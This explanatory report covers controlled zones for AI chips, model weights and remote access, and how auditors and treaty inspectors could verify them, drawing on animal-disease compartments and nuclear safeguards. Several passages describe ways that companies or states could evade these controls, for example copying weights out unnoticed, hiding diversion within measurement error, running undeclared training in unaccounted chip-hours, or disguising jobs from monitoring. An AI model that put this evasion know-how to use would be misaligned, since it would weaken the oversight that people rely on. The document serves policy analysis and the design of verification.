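# Defining and Auditing Controlled Zones for AI Compute, Models and Access

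## What a controlled zone is and the two ways of defining one

A controlled zone is a bounded set of chips, model weights or users to which special rules apply. Examples include a data center with government approval to receive restricted AI chips, the secured cluster where a company keeps its most capable model, and a list of vetted customers who may use a version of that model closed to the public. Governments create such zones through export law and procurement rules, companies create them through their own security policies, and researchers have proposed them for treaties. Someone has to write down what belongs to the zone, and someone else, such as an auditor, inspector or regulator, has to check whether that description is accurate. Both tasks are harder when the chips, weights or users are connected to a network.

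"Zone" has another meaning in AI policy. CFG's *AI data centres in Europe*, a think tank's submission to the European Commission, proposes "Special Compute Zones" where builders would get permits within 180 days. Planning zones like these mainly speed up construction and are a separate subject.

### Chips, weights and access

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) gives four reasons why chips are the easiest thing to control. Outsiders can detect large-scale AI work because it takes thousands of specialized chips in a data center that uses a lot of electricity. Chips are physical objects, so whoever holds them can keep others from using them. Regulators can count chips and measure their computing power. A handful of firms dominate the key steps of production, so regulators have only a few places where they need to start counting.

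Model weights are the numbers that a model learns in training, and anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run the model. Sastry and colleagues class trained models with data and algorithms as goods that people share easily and that use does not deplete. Copying weights leaves the originals in place, so a stocktake would not reveal the theft as it would for a stolen chip. A zone for weights therefore depends on its history as well as its present state, because securing it today does not recover a copy that has already got out. Legitimate copies also make the count harder. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for outside audits of the leading AI companies, lists checkpoints (snapshots saved during training), variants tuned for particular customers, and weights that a developer has transferred to a data center under a customer's control.

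Remote access is a service that lets customers use chips or a model over a network without possessing either. A customer may rent chips and run its own software on them, or may only send questions to a model that someone else runs. Neither arrangement ships anything, so customs has nothing to inspect. Ansari (2026) points out in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that US export controls on chips rest on the assumption that restricted parties cannot get equivalent computing power through cloud services, but provide no way to ensure this. A US rule on remote access addresses that gap.

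Chips, model weights and access can be in the same building and still leave it separately. The weights can leave while the chips stay, and a user abroad can get most of the value of both through a browser without either leaving.

### Lines and practices

Under a *boundary-based definition*, a chip or other item is in the zone if it is inside a specified boundary, such as a national border, a site fence or a network perimeter.

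A *practice-based definition* defines the zone by control practices that someone must maintain, regardless of location, such as vetting customers, logging jobs, keeping networks separate or limiting egress (data leaving a system or network). Determining whether a chip is in the zone requires checking what the people responsible for it do and whether they are still doing it. The distinction is older than AI. Veterinary authorities recognize disease-free areas on a map and also disease-free "compartments", which are groups of animals under a common biosecurity regime.

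A physical boundary is quick to check. An inspector can visit the site and compare the serial numbers on the racks with a list, and even inspectors who distrust each other will usually agree on whether a building is in country A. But this check doesn't cover what crosses the boundary by cable or how the operator behaves inside it, so a well-fenced site with a careless operator would pass.

A zone defined by practices is easier to extend across locations than one defined by a physical boundary. A rule about vetting and logging can cover three sites in three countries, or a remote customer outside any fence. The drawback is that most of the evidence consists of records that the operator produces. Cloud providers already keep data on chip-hours, hardware type, network layout and power draw for billing and fraud detection, and Ansari rates this as usable for monitoring today. But each provider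 has data only on its own customers, and a customer whom one provider refuses can split its work among several others, or across jurisdictions. Software that uses such data to infer whether a job is AI training has reached 95% accuracy on cooperative systems, but nobody has systematically tested it against customers who disguise their jobs. Practice-based rules also use words like "adequate" that require judgment, and a practice can lapse without any physical change that an inspector could see.

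Ownership and customer status are hard to classify. They work like lines, since a legal fact about a company settles the matter regardless of its conduct. But establishing that fact takes know-your-customer checks (on who a customer is, who owns it and for whom it acts), which are practices. Many zones similarly combine a formal line with the practices that keep it accurate.

### One data center, four countries

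Suppose a firm from country B owns a data center in country A and rents chips there to a customer from country C. The customer trains a model on the chips, stores the weights in the data center and sells a chat service to users in country D. Whether the chips, the weights and the chat service fall in the controlled zone depends on how the rule defines the zone.

| Where the line runs | Inside the zone | Outside the zone |
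|---|---|---|
| Border of A | These chips, the stored weights, and every other data center in A | The customer's staff, who log in from C; the users in D |
| Site fence | The chips and weights in this building | Chips next door; the customer's staff; the users in D |
| Network perimeter | Every machine on the network, including any at another site; the stored weights | Machines in the same building on other networks; the users in D, whose requests arrive through a gateway |
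| Owner (firms from B) | The firm's chips here and in all other countries | The weights, which belong to the customer; the users in D |
| Customer (firms from C) | The chips for as long as the customer rents them, here or elsewhere; its weights and accounts | The same chips after the rental ends; other tenants; the users in D, unless the rule also counts customers of the customer |
| A set of practices | Any chips, weights and accounts that the responsible firms manage as the rule demands, at any site | The same items once the practices lapse |

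These definitions give different results if the customer copies the weights to a server in C. The copy crosses the border, the fence and the network perimeter, but only the network perimeter has a point where a machine could have recorded the transfer. Under the owner test nothing has changed, because no chip has a new owner. Under the customer test the zone now includes the new copy. Whether the copying breaks a practice-based zone depends on whether the list of practices includes a limit on egress.

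Or suppose one of the users in D is buying on behalf of a buyer the rule was meant to keep out. A location test would miss this, because the border and the fence are intact and every chip is in its rack. A customer test would miss it too if it covered only the firm from C and not that firm's clients.

In a third, less obvious case, the firm from B lays a cable to a second data center across the border and runs one training job over both. Sastry and colleagues use "cluster" for any computing power that works as a single system, even when its parts are far apart. In that sense, the two data centers are now one cluster that spans a national border. A rule that caps the chips at each site would still apply to them separately, and both would be within the limit.

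No row of the table is right for every risk. A fence helps prevent hardware theft but does little to control who uses the hardware.

### Scope, evidence and independence

The *audit scope* is the set of systems, people and records that an auditor will examine. It can be smaller than the zone, and problems often arise in the part left out. SOC 2, for example, is a reporting standard of the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) that cloud companies use to show customers their security controls. The essay *Understand the Reality of the SOC 2 Checkbox* notes that the company under audit decides which systems the report covers and also picks the auditor. Management can also exclude a subcontractor's services from the description of the company's system, which the US Department of Labor's *Comparison of SOC 1, SOC 2, and SOC for Cybersecurity Examinations* (2022) calls the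 carve-out method. In the four-country example, the report could therefore omit a maintenance contractor with keys to the server room.

The AICPA is revising its SOC 2 criteria. Draft criteria for judging controls are open for comment until January 15, 2027 (O'Bannon, 2026, *AICPA Proposes Update of SOC 2 Trust Services Criteria*). A separate proposal covers the criteria for describing the system (O'Bannon, 2026, *AICPA Seeks Feedback on Proposed Updates to SOC 2 Description Criteria*).

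Brundage and colleagues use the term "abstraction error" for drawing a conclusion about the whole after examining only a part. For example, an audit may cover the flagship product but miss a riskier internal model, or correctly assess settings that engineers change the following week. Components that are safe individually may also be unsafe together. The abstraction error most relevant to controlled zones is boundary mismatch, where a company guards its public interface well but leaves weight storage or training systems comparatively exposed. An auditor who tests only the interface will report good security, but a thief who has the weights can run the model without any of the interface's protections. Brundage and colleagues propose auditing the company as a whole, including its computing hardware and decision-making, which is sound in principle but much more expensive.

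The weakest evidence an auditor can use is the company's own statement. Documents and interviews are stronger, followed by tests that the auditor runs, and then by monitoring that the company cannot switch off or edit. Much AI regulation relies on the weaker kinds. The EU's AI Act, for example, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. Ansari finds that the EU, the US and the UK have all relied on figures that developers report themselves, with no independent technical way to verify them.

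Independence means that the auditor has nothing to gain from a favorable answer. Brundage and colleagues want lead auditors with no direct equity in the company they audit, fees that do not depend on results, and waiting periods for people who move between auditor and company. Other professions often treat a client as a threat to independence once it supplies 10% or 15% of a firm's annual fees. That benchmark may be hard to meet in a field with so few clients.

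According to Mondaq's *The Delve Scandal*, a whistleblower alleges that Delve, a compliance startup, generated fraudulent audit reports and made up evidence of controls for hundreds of customers. Delve disputes parts of this. A notice on AICPA's *System and Organization Controls* page mentions an inquiry into anonymous allegations about an unnamed compliance vendor.

### Working on one day and working all year

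An auditor can assess whether a control is well designed or whether it worked over a period, and SOC 2 has a separate report for each. A Type 1 (or Type I) report describes controls on a specified date, while a Type 2 report covers a period, usually 6 to 12 months according to Wolters Kluwer (2022). Other audit standards make the same distinction. In AUASB's *Types of Reports*, Australian guidance on investment managers, a Type 1 report covers whether controls were suitably designed as at a date, and a Type 2 report also covers whether they "operated effectively throughout the specified period". According to the US Department of Labor comparison, a SOC 2 Type 2 report contains a description of the system, a written assertion by management, the auditor's opinion, and the auditor's tests with their results.

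A rule might require two people to approve every transfer of weights out of a cluster. For a Type 1 report, the auditor checks on March 1 that the approval software requires two approvals. For a Type 2 report, the auditor samples the transfers from January to June and checks that each had two approvals. If an engineer switched the requirement off for a weekend in April, the Type 1 auditor will miss it, but the Type 2 auditor will catch it if the sample includes transfers from that weekend.

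An auditor can confirm in one visit that a building stands in A, but not that a practice has been kept up. A practice-based zone therefore needs at least Type 2 evidence, and even that only covers the past. Mondaq warns that customers read SOC 2 reports as if they described security in real time. The usual remedy is continuous monitoring, which checks that controls work throughout a period. Brundage and colleagues propose setting the frequency of checks by how quickly things change: yearly or half-yearly for governance, after each training run or release, and automatically and constantly for software settings. They would also have a certificate lapse or drop in grade when the facts behind it change.

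### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI assurance levels (AALs), which describe how sure an auditor of an AI company can be. The top level relies partly on attestation, a cryptographically signed statement from hardware about its identity or the software it runs.

| Level | Time and access | Can detect | Cannot detect | Readiness, as judged in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
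| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; tests through the model's interface, a few internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps between policy and documents | Gaps between documents and practice; undisclosed systems; deliberate concealment | Achievable now |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; partial view of system internals, samples of logs, records of computing use, staff interviews | Negligence; cherry-picked test results | Problems outside the sample; hidden systems; sophisticated fraud | Early to mid-2026 |
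| AAL-3, high | Several years; full access to all models, authority to examine anything | Most concealment; undisclosed major training runs | Compromised monitoring equipment; collusion among several parties | Uncertain, possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; hardware attestation, unannounced inspections, several independent teams | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Wholly new evasion techniques; unknown flaws in well-studied cryptography | Uncertain, possibly late 2027 |

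The 2027 dates depend on significant investment beginning soon. The authors judge AAL-3 to be at least very difficult today and AAL-4 to be infeasible. They recommend AAL-1 as a floor for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. They roughly estimate that an audit would cost $300,000–$600,000 at AAL-1, about $1 million or more at AAL-2, and several million dollars a year at higher levels. Several of them work at organizations that assess AI systems, including METR and Apollo Research, so they have first-hand knowledge of the practical limits and a stake in the field's growth.

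For controlled zones, the gap between AAL-2 and AAL-3 matters most. Most claims about zones are negative: no chip has left, no other copy of the weights exists, no barred customer has had access. An AAL-2 auditor assumes that the sampled areas are typical and that the company is not actively deceiving anyone. The audit supports a negative claim only if those assumptions hold, and the levels that would relax them are not yet available.

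### The questions for each case

The cases that follow run from livestock to test environments for AI agents, and the same four questions apply to each.

1. What does the zone hold: chips, weights, access, or (outside AI) something else?
2. How does the rule define the zone, by a line, by practices, or by a line that depends on practices?
3. What evidence does an auditor get, from whom, and for what period?
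4. What breaks the zone once the systems in it are networked?

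## Animal disease control: zones and compartments

The World Organisation for Animal Health (WOAH, formerly the OIE) is an intergovernmental body that writes standards for trade in animals and animal products. When a country reports an outbreak of bird flu or foot and mouth disease, other countries often stop buying its livestock, even from unaffected farms. Under WOAH's Terrestrial Animal Health Code, the country can continue part of that trade in two ways. It can draw a *zone* around healthy animals, or it can approve a *compartment*, which is a group of animals, on one or more farms, protected from the disease by shared precautions. Countries follow the Code voluntarily, though World Trade Organization (WTO) rules give them a strong incentive.

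WOAH's Code chapter *Zoning and compartmentalisation* (2024) defines the animals in a zone "primarily on a geographical basis" and those in a compartment "primarily by management and husbandry practices related to biosecurity". Biosecurity means measures that stop disease from entering or spreading, such as disinfecting trucks. Farms in one compartment can be in different parts of a country.

The word "primarily" leaves room for overlap. A zone also needs biosecurity, because infected pigs can be trucked across its boundary. Anyone approving a compartment also has to consider its location, because a nearby livestock market or wild bird migration route can expose its farms to more disease than their precautions can handle.

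### Setting up and supervising a compartment

A government's veterinary authority has the final say over both zones and compartments. It sets and publishes the limits of a zone, which follow natural, artificial or legal boundaries. It also sets the criteria for a compartment and informs the companies concerned. A company runs the compartment day to day and supplies most of the evidence, but only the authority can grant, suspend or revoke the compartment's status.

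WOAH's *Application of compartmentalisation* (2018 edition) sets out what the company should document. The company starts by listing every part of the compartment, including farms, feed mills and slaughterhouses, and describing how the parts relate. This is stricter than SOC 2, which lets management leave a subcontractor out of the description.

The company then writes a biosecurity plan. The plan lists the pathways by which the disease could get in, such as animals, vehicles, people, equipment, feed, water, insects and air. For each pathway, the company identifies critical control points, where it can block the disease, and chooses a measure for each one. For vehicles, the control point might be the farm gate and the measure a wash with disinfectant. The plan also covers staff training, corrective action and reporting to the authority. The company has to reassess the risks at least once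 a year.

A compartment needs an animal identification system, because nobody can check it without knowing which animals belong to it. Ideally each animal has its own identifier and the company records all its movements. That is impractical for day-old chicks, so the authority has to assure traceability another way. Other records include births and deaths, feed sources, laboratory tests and a visitors' logbook.

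Surveillance covers the animals inside the compartment, to catch an infection early, as well as nearby farms and others linked to it. If disease appears in the surrounding area, the authority has to re-evaluate the compartment and consider stricter measures, even if nothing inside has changed.

The authority also inspects facilities, records and surveillance procedures. WOAH asks for "periodic" inspections and continuous supervision, but neither chapter sets an interval, so each country chooses its own. The company's documents must show that it applies its measures consistently, so the evidence is closer to a Type 2 report than a Type 1.

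Many authorities struggle with basics such as identifying animals and tracing their movements. In its second monitoring report, WOAH (2025) found that only 15 of the 37 members evaluated on this ability between 2017 and 2023 reached the minimum level. Paquier (2026), in *Implementation of WOAH Standards on zoning and compartmentalisation*, reports that 6 of 35 members had improved in the competency most relevant to compartments since their last evaluation.

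### Losing and regaining free status

The authority should suspend a compartment's disease-free status as soon as it suspects the disease is present. If tests confirm the disease, the authority revokes the status and notifies importing countries. The authority also suspends export certification after a serious breach of biosecurity, even if every bird is healthy. The compartment regains its status only after the company restores the original level of biosecurity and the authority approves the compartment again.

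A zone stays disease-free as long as surveillance finds no disease and the zone still meets the conditions under which it was set up. After an outbreak, the authority can draw a *containment zone* around all the linked cases. The rest of the country loses its free status until the authority shows that the containment zone works. To do so, it must either go at least two incubation periods without a new case after disposing of the last infected animal, or surround the infected area with an outer ring that has had no outbreak for two incubation periods. The area outside loses its status again if a case later appears where there should be none.

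A whole country can also lose its status through poor compliance. WOAH reports that countries lost ten official disease-free statuses between 2016 and 2023. Disease had returned in four cases, and the other six involved some other failure to comply with the standards. There were few cases, but a territory's status appears to depend heavily on the practices followed there.

### Poultry compartments in Britain

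WOAH proposed compartments in 2004, and the United Kingdom was the first country to apply the idea to breeding poultry, according to the British Poultry Council's *DEFRA Compartments*. Breeding companies are good candidates because their birds are valuable enough to justify the cost of strict biosecurity. The British scheme is voluntary and covers avian influenza and Newcastle disease. Defra, the UK's environment and farming ministry, sets out the rules in the 60-page *Compartments for the protection against Avian Influenza and Newcastle Disease* (2023).

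Aviagen, a poultry breeding company, is a member of the compartments scheme. In a leaflet for customers, Aviagen (2019) describes the scheme's purpose as exporting chicks and eggs from approved farms during an outbreak. Government veterinarians inspect the farms, and the government publishes a list, *Approved premises in the compartments scheme*, with a separate approval number for each site. In December 2025 the list showed one Aviagen farm as withdrawn.

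Approval does not guarantee exports. When disease breaks out in the UK, some importing countries usually suspend trade. They may exempt farms in the scheme, but each country decides for itself, according to the government's *Avian influenza (bird flu) and Newcastle disease prevention*. Aviagen likewise says the benefit depends on recognition by officials in the importing country. None of this shows how much a compartment has exported during an outbreak.

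Britain also imports from compartments in other countries. In February 2023 Defra spent a week in the United States auditing a scheme meant to keep hatching eggs and day-old chicks moving to Britain from areas under disease restrictions. According to Defra's *Audit report of US poultry compartments*, the scheme had two certified compartments, one dating from 2017 and the other from 2019, owned by different breeding companies. Defra assessed how the Americans designed, managed and administered the scheme. An importer that does this is auditing the exporter's auditor, a check that a company does not face when it chooses its own SOC 2 auditor.

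### Why importers accept or refuse

For six diseases, WOAH officially recognizes countries and zones, but not compartments, as free (or, for one of the six, as low-risk). A country can publish a self-declaration that a compartment is free of some other disease, or persuade each trading partner separately to accept the compartment. WOAH published 151 self-declarations between 2018 and 2023: 124 for whole countries, 20 for zones and 7 for compartments. These counts are a poor measure of how widely compartments are accepted, because an exporter can reach a bilateral agreement without publishing anything.

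It is unclear how often importers accept compartments, and the best evidence on acceptance concerns zones. WOAH's *Transparency and trust improve acceptance of zones by trade partners* summarizes a study that combined a survey of members with statistical analysis. Importers and exporters both ranked transparency as the most important factor, followed by trust in the certification system and use of WOAH's standards. Both also wanted a stable disease situation. Exporters cared more than importers about having a bilateral procedure in place. Paquier cautions that some answers reflect respondents' perceptions and that the analysis of acceptance is limited by a small sample and the quality of the data.

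If compartments are similar, a well-run farm can lose its market because the importer distrusts the government vouching for the farm. The exporter may never learn why. When governments notified the WTO of animal health rules that departed from WOAH's standards, they gave no clear explanation in 65% of cases. WOAH advises trading partners to agree on terms before an outbreak, when neither side is under pressure.

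### The revision under way since 2025

In 2021, 67% of WOAH members with a disease present or suspected reported zoning as a control measure, up from about 40% in 2005. But *WOAH Standards on Zoning and Compartmentalisation* (Murai, 2026) reports that members' comments showed an incomplete and inconsistent understanding of how zones work, especially containment zones. It also lists the expense of zoning among the lessons of a global forum in December 2025. At a regional workshop in April 2026, members said they needed plans to sustain zones and compartments and cost-benefit analyses to justify them (WOAH, 2026).

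An expert group that WOAH convened in May 2025 recommended separate chapters for zones and compartments, under a general chapter on their shared principles (WOAH, 2025). It also wanted the definition of a zone to cover areas with the same health status but different management practices. The draft definition in WOAH (2026) accordingly lets a zone have either a specific health status or "specific animal health management measures". Two areas free of the same disease could then be separate zones if their management measures differ. This would bring the definition of a zone closer to that of a compartment.

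WOAH's new draft chapter, *Application of zoning*, requires the authority not only to draw a boundary and watch for disease, but also to keep the animals inside separate from those outside, apply biosecurity, and trace movements. The authority must also provide enough staff and money for this work and audit the surveillance, laboratory tests and certificates. WOAH's companion draft, *Defining, establishing and maintaining subpopulations of animals*, still distinguishes zones from compartments essentially by geography and management, and also allows countries to use other methods, such as separating animals by vaccination.

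APHIS, the US Department of Agriculture's animal health agency, objected that the revision removes language on biosecurity plans from the general chapter, and asked WOAH to restore it in the chapter on compartments. The objection seems sound, because without a detailed plan an auditor has little to check a company's conduct against.

WOAH had not adopted the drafts by its General Session in May 2026. Its standards commission had only asked for comments on them by July 3, and planned further work on the general chapter after its September meeting, according to WOAH (2026). Adoption therefore looks unlikely before the 2027 session, and until then the 2021 text applies.

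### Disease routes and network routes

WOAH wrote these standards for animals, so they apply to AI only by analogy. Compartments can work because the authority approves each one for a specific disease and therefore knows which pathogen to look for. Veterinarians know how that pathogen spreads, and laboratories can test for it. If it gets in anyway, the company can cull the flock, disinfect and start again. These conditions hold to different degrees for chips, weights and remote access.

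| Condition | Poultry | Chips | Model weights | Remote access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known target | Yes: a named virus | Yes: a listed type of chip | Mostly: a known file, but also altered copies of it | Partly: a barred customer is easier to define than a harmful use |
| Known routes | Mostly: vehicles, people, feed, wild birds | Mostly: someone has to carry the chip out | Partly: any outgoing connection, backup or portable drive | Partly: the login is known, but the user may act for someone else |
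| Test for failure | Yes: laboratory tests | Yes: count the chips and check their identities | No: the original stays in place after a theft | Partly: logs record what an account did, but not for whom |
| Recovery | Yes: cull, disinfect and restock | Sometimes: if someone finds the chip | No: nobody can be sure of deleting every copy | Partly: the provider can close the account, but the user keeps the results |

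The analogy is weakest for model weights. A poultry compartment is designed to keep a virus out, but a zone for weights has to stop files from leaving, which makes it more like a containment zone. An authority shows that a containment zone is working by looking for the disease in the rest of the country and finding none. Nobody can search the world's private servers for a stolen model, so an auditor has to rely mainly on records of what left the network.

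Networks also remove some of the protection that farms get from distance and time. Surveillance outside a compartment can concentrate on its neighbors and the farms it deals with, but a data center is exposed to every machine that can connect to it, wherever that machine is. Veterinarians can use a disease's incubation period to decide how long to wait before treating the absence of new cases as good news, but there is no such period for a stolen file, because the thief may wait years to use it or use it only in private.

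Unlike a virus, an intruder might study a company's security plan to find a route that the company forgot. A network can gain a new route whenever an engineer opens a connection or creates an account, so a yearly review would be far too infrequent.

Some of WOAH's method could still carry over. A data center operator could list every route out of a cluster, including backups, software updates, maintenance staff and remote administration, and assign a control point to each. A regulator could suspend a site's approval on suspicion of a breach, without waiting for proof of theft. It could also give linked sites a single status, as WOAH does for the farms in a compartment. If two data centers share administrator accounts, an intruder in one may be able to reach the other, so a suspected breach at either should suspend the approval of both.

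## Nuclear safeguards and proposed treaties on AI data centers

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries do not divert uranium or plutonium from power plants and other peaceful uses to weapons. These checks, called safeguards, rely on bookkeeping because inspectors can weigh the plutonium, whereas a veterinarian has to infer from samples whether a virus is present. Several researchers want to apply similar bookkeeping to AI chips as part of a treaty that would limit how countries develop AI.

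### The material balance area

The operator of a nuclear plant keeps accounts for each *material balance area*, and the IAEA verifies them. An area qualifies if someone can determine how much nuclear material enters or leaves in each transfer and, whenever necessary, how much is inside. The boundary therefore runs where measurement is possible, which may be at the plant's fence or at a wall inside it. The IAEA can combine areas at different sites into one, or put many small users into a single "catch-all" area. If a step in the process involves commercial secrets, the state can ask for a special area around it, so that inspectors can measure what goes in and comes out without studying the step itself.

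At intervals the operator takes stock and closes the balance:

*material unaccounted for = opening inventory + additions − removals − closing inventory*

A plant that makes reactor fuel from plutonium might start the year with 400 kg, receive 1,000 kg, ship 990 kg and find 405 kg at the end. Its books would show 410 kg, so 5 kg would be unaccounted for.

The IAEA judges such a gap against the *significant quantity*, the approximate amount of material that might be enough to make a nuclear explosive. For plutonium this is 8 kg. A plant that handles powders and liquids almost never has a gap of exactly zero, because every measurement has some error. The IAEA expects a plutonium fuel plant to close its balance with a standard error of 0.5%, and a reprocessing plant, which extracts plutonium from spent fuel, with an error of 1%. For a fuel plant that handles 1,000 kg a year, 0.5% is 5 kg, so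 the gap in the example is unremarkable.

A diverter can exploit this by taking an amount that looks like measurement error, and the IAEA lists "diversion into MUF" (material unaccounted for) among the known methods of concealment. The problem grows with the size of the plant. Suppose inspectors set the alarm threshold at a gap that measurement error alone would exceed one year in twenty. If errors are normally distributed and grow in proportion to the amount handled, a loss of 8 kg would trigger the alarm with the following probabilities.

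| Plant | Plutonium handled per year | Standard error | Alarm level | Chance of detecting an 8 kg loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small fuel plant | 100 kg | 0.5 kg | 0.8 kg | Nearly 100% |
| Larger fuel plant | 1,000 kg | 5 kg | 8.2 kg | 48% |
| Large reprocessing plant | 8,000 kg | 80 kg | 132 kg | 6% |

At the large reprocessing plant, a theft would barely raise the chance of an alarm. One remedy is to close the material balance much more often than once a year, using data that the operator supplies almost in real time. Another is to add evidence that doesn't depend on weighing.

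The arithmetic is easier for separate, identifiable objects such as finished fuel assemblies. In an area that holds only such items, the material unaccounted for should be zero, and any other result calls for an investigation. AI chips are items in this sense. If a data center starts with 10,000 chips, receives 2,000, scraps 300 and has 11,690 at the end, exactly 10 are missing, and measurement error can't explain the difference.

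### Plans, seals and cameras

Inspectors can rely on the accounts only if they know the building, because material could leave through an undeclared pipe or back door without passing a measuring point. A state therefore has to send the IAEA the design of each facility, including its layout, the flow of material through it and its accounting procedures. It must provide preliminary information as soon as it decides to build. Inspectors then carry out *design information verification*, in which they visit the new plant to check that it matches the declared design and return periodically to check that it still does. The IAEA keeps the right to do this until it has verified that the plant is decommissioned.

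Between visits, the IAEA relies on seals and cameras to maintain what it calls continuity of knowledge. Seals are meant to show tampering, so they don't have to be strong. Active seals contain a battery-powered circuit that monitors a loop, often of optical fiber, and logs every opening and closing. Inspectors can read some of them remotely. They also have to examine the container and the way the seal is attached, because someone could open the container elsewhere and leave the seal intact. A broken seal doesn't prove that anyone took material, so inspectors have to measure the contents again.

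Operators could also hide a shortfall by borrowing material from another plant on the day of an inspection. To prevent this, the IAEA inspects related plants at the same time or arrives at short notice on random dates. Serial numbers would make this harder to do with AI chips, if nobody can forge them.

### From single sites to whole states

A state can keep good accounts at every site it has declared and still have undeclared sites. In the 1990s, after the discovery of undeclared nuclear material and activities in some states, the IAEA set out to verify that declarations were complete as well as correct. In 1997, its member states adopted a model additional protocol that allows inspectors to visit more kinds of places, normally with at least 24 hours' notice. The notice can be as short as two hours for a building on a site they are already inspecting.

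The IAEA also began to plan its inspections around the state as a whole. Its analysts work out plausible sequences of steps by which a state could obtain one significant quantity. In one of the IAEA's examples, the state removes spent fuel from a declared store, secretly reprocesses it at a declared plant, and turns the plutonium into metal at an undeclared location. An inspector who checked only the store's accounts might detect the removal of the fuel but would not learn about the metal production.

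Inspectors look for undeclared work by wiping surfaces with clean cloth and sending the samples to laboratories, where particles a few thousandths of a millimeter across can reveal what was once handled in a building. If the IAEA finds no sign of diversion or undeclared activity in a state with an additional protocol, it can draw the "broader conclusion" that all nuclear material there remains in peaceful use. It first did so in 1999. The IAEA still uses the accounts from material balance areas, but now as one input to a judgment about the whole country.

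### Inspecting AI data centers

Proposals for AI have a similar division between correctness and completeness. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper by researchers at the think tank RAND and elsewhere, separates declared from undeclared computing. For declared computing, a verifier has to confirm that the developer produced its models and their outputs as it claims, and that the models have the properties a treaty requires. For undeclared computing, the verifier has to confirm that operators have accounted for all use of the known data centers, and that nobody has a hidden data center or a large, scattered collection of chips. The paper covers only projects that use thousands of chips for several months.

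Baker and colleagues propose six layers of verification. One uses security features inside the chips to log the chips' activity. Two use separate devices: network taps, which intercept data passing between chips, and sensors that measure quantities such as power use. The other three rely on whistleblower programs, interviews with staff and the work of national intelligence agencies. Each layer, if complete, could in principle verify compliance by itself, so a country that defeated one would still have to defeat the rest.

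In their assessment, the layers based on people need little new technology, but nobody knows how well those layers would work, because that depends on how many employees know about a violation and how loyal those employees are. The chip and sensor layers could provide firmer evidence, but a determined state could probably get around them until much more research is done.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) first proposes that countries declare their data centers and that international inspectors visit them, count the chips and install cameras to make sure that no chip leaves unnoticed. This could start immediately if governments granted access. Using the chips themselves to verify their location would make some visits unnecessary, but would require chips that are harder to tamper with.

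The accounts also need a reliable opening inventory. Monitors could start counting new chips at the factory. Ansari counts fewer than two dozen plants able to make sufficiently advanced chips in 2023, so a registry would be more practical than for an ordinary commodity. For chips that companies bought before a treaty, inspectors would have to start from what each country reports, so a country could leave 5,000 old chips off its first declaration and still pass every later count.

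Design information verification would carry over to data centers fairly directly. An inspector could compare the building with its plans and look for omitted rooms. The chips in a hidden room would need electricity and cooling, so the inspector could also compare the power entering the site with the declared number of chips. This comparison is weaker if the site hosts other computing, because power use alone does not distinguish AI training from, say, climate simulation. A treaty could therefore require declared sites to host no other computing. That would give operators one fewer explanation for an odd power reading, but would force them to move other customers elsewhere.

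Ansari rates 20 mechanisms on a four-step scale: currently deployable, near-term, requires research and development (R&D), and speculative. The table pairs some of them with their closest nuclear counterparts.

| Nuclear safeguards | AI data centers | Rating | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspectors count fuel assemblies | Inspectors count chips | Currently deployable | Takes many staff and gives no view between visits |
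| Accounts of every transfer | A registry that follows each chip from factory to destruction | Near-term | Secure identifiers need more research |
| Monitors of reactor power | Power meters | Currently deployable for coarse detection | Other heavy computing looks similar |
| Unattended measuring instruments | Meters on the chip that count operations | Requires R&D | No working prototype |
| Operating records | Training records that a verifier can partly replay | Requires R&D | The methods are not yet provably secure or efficient |

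The mechanisms a treaty would need most are among the least mature. Ansari cites an estimate that on-chip mechanisms would take 18 months to 4 years to develop, and that it would take another 4 years before enough chips have them. Chip production may be less concentrated by then, making the new designs harder to impose. The maturity ratings are one author's reading of published work, and secret programs may be further along.

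Physical inspection gets the top rating because people already know how to visit a building and count what is in it. Catching a state that is deceiving the inspectors is much harder. Brundage and colleagues place short-notice inspections designed to catch such deception in the top level of their four-level scheme, which they consider infeasible today.

Perfect security may be unnecessary, however. Ansari argues that monitoring hardware should meet the standard of an IAEA seal, which a state may be able to defeat, but not without leaving evidence. Opening and altering thousands of chips one by one would be impractical even for a government. A flaw inserted at the factory is a more serious threat because it could affect an entire production run.

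### Balancing the books for chip-hours

Counting chips shows that they are present, but not how they have been used. Scher and Thiergart therefore describe "compute accounting", which applies the material balance equation used for plutonium to chip-hours. A data center keeps a register of how its chips are used, a verifier confirms as many entries as possible, and the operator must then show that the remaining chip-hours are too few for a forbidden training run.

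A data center with 10,000 Nvidia H100s, a widely used AI chip, provides 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If the verifier confirms 6 million hours of declared work, and power readings show that the chips were idle for another 800,000, then 400,000 hours, or about 6%, are unaccounted for. An H100 can perform roughly 10^15 operations per second. At half that speed, the missing hours are enough for about 7 × 10^23 operations.

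If a treaty capped training runs at 10^24 operations, the site could hide a forbidden run in less than two months. A site ten times as large with the same 6% gap could do so in about four days. As at a large reprocessing plant, a percentage error that would be tolerable at a small facility is too large in absolute terms at a big one. The largest AI data centers, where compute accounting matters most, would also need it to be the most accurate.

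The main way to confirm an entry is to run part of the declared job again and compare the results. The verifier needs the developer's code and data for this, so Scher and Thiergart propose doing it in a data center that both sides trust not to leak secrets, which they say would be hard to achieve. Inferring the type of work from outside measurements would be less intrusive, but a state could disguise its jobs.

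### A treaty draft with a limit of 16 chips

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) go beyond verification and draft a treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that considers superhuman AI built with present methods likely to end in catastrophe. Their agreement would halt dangerous advances in AI until development can continue without such risks. No government has proposed it. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) presents it as an example of what an agreement could look like. The website If Anyone Builds It has a similar text, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, whose writers caution that they are not policymakers and are not well versed in international law.

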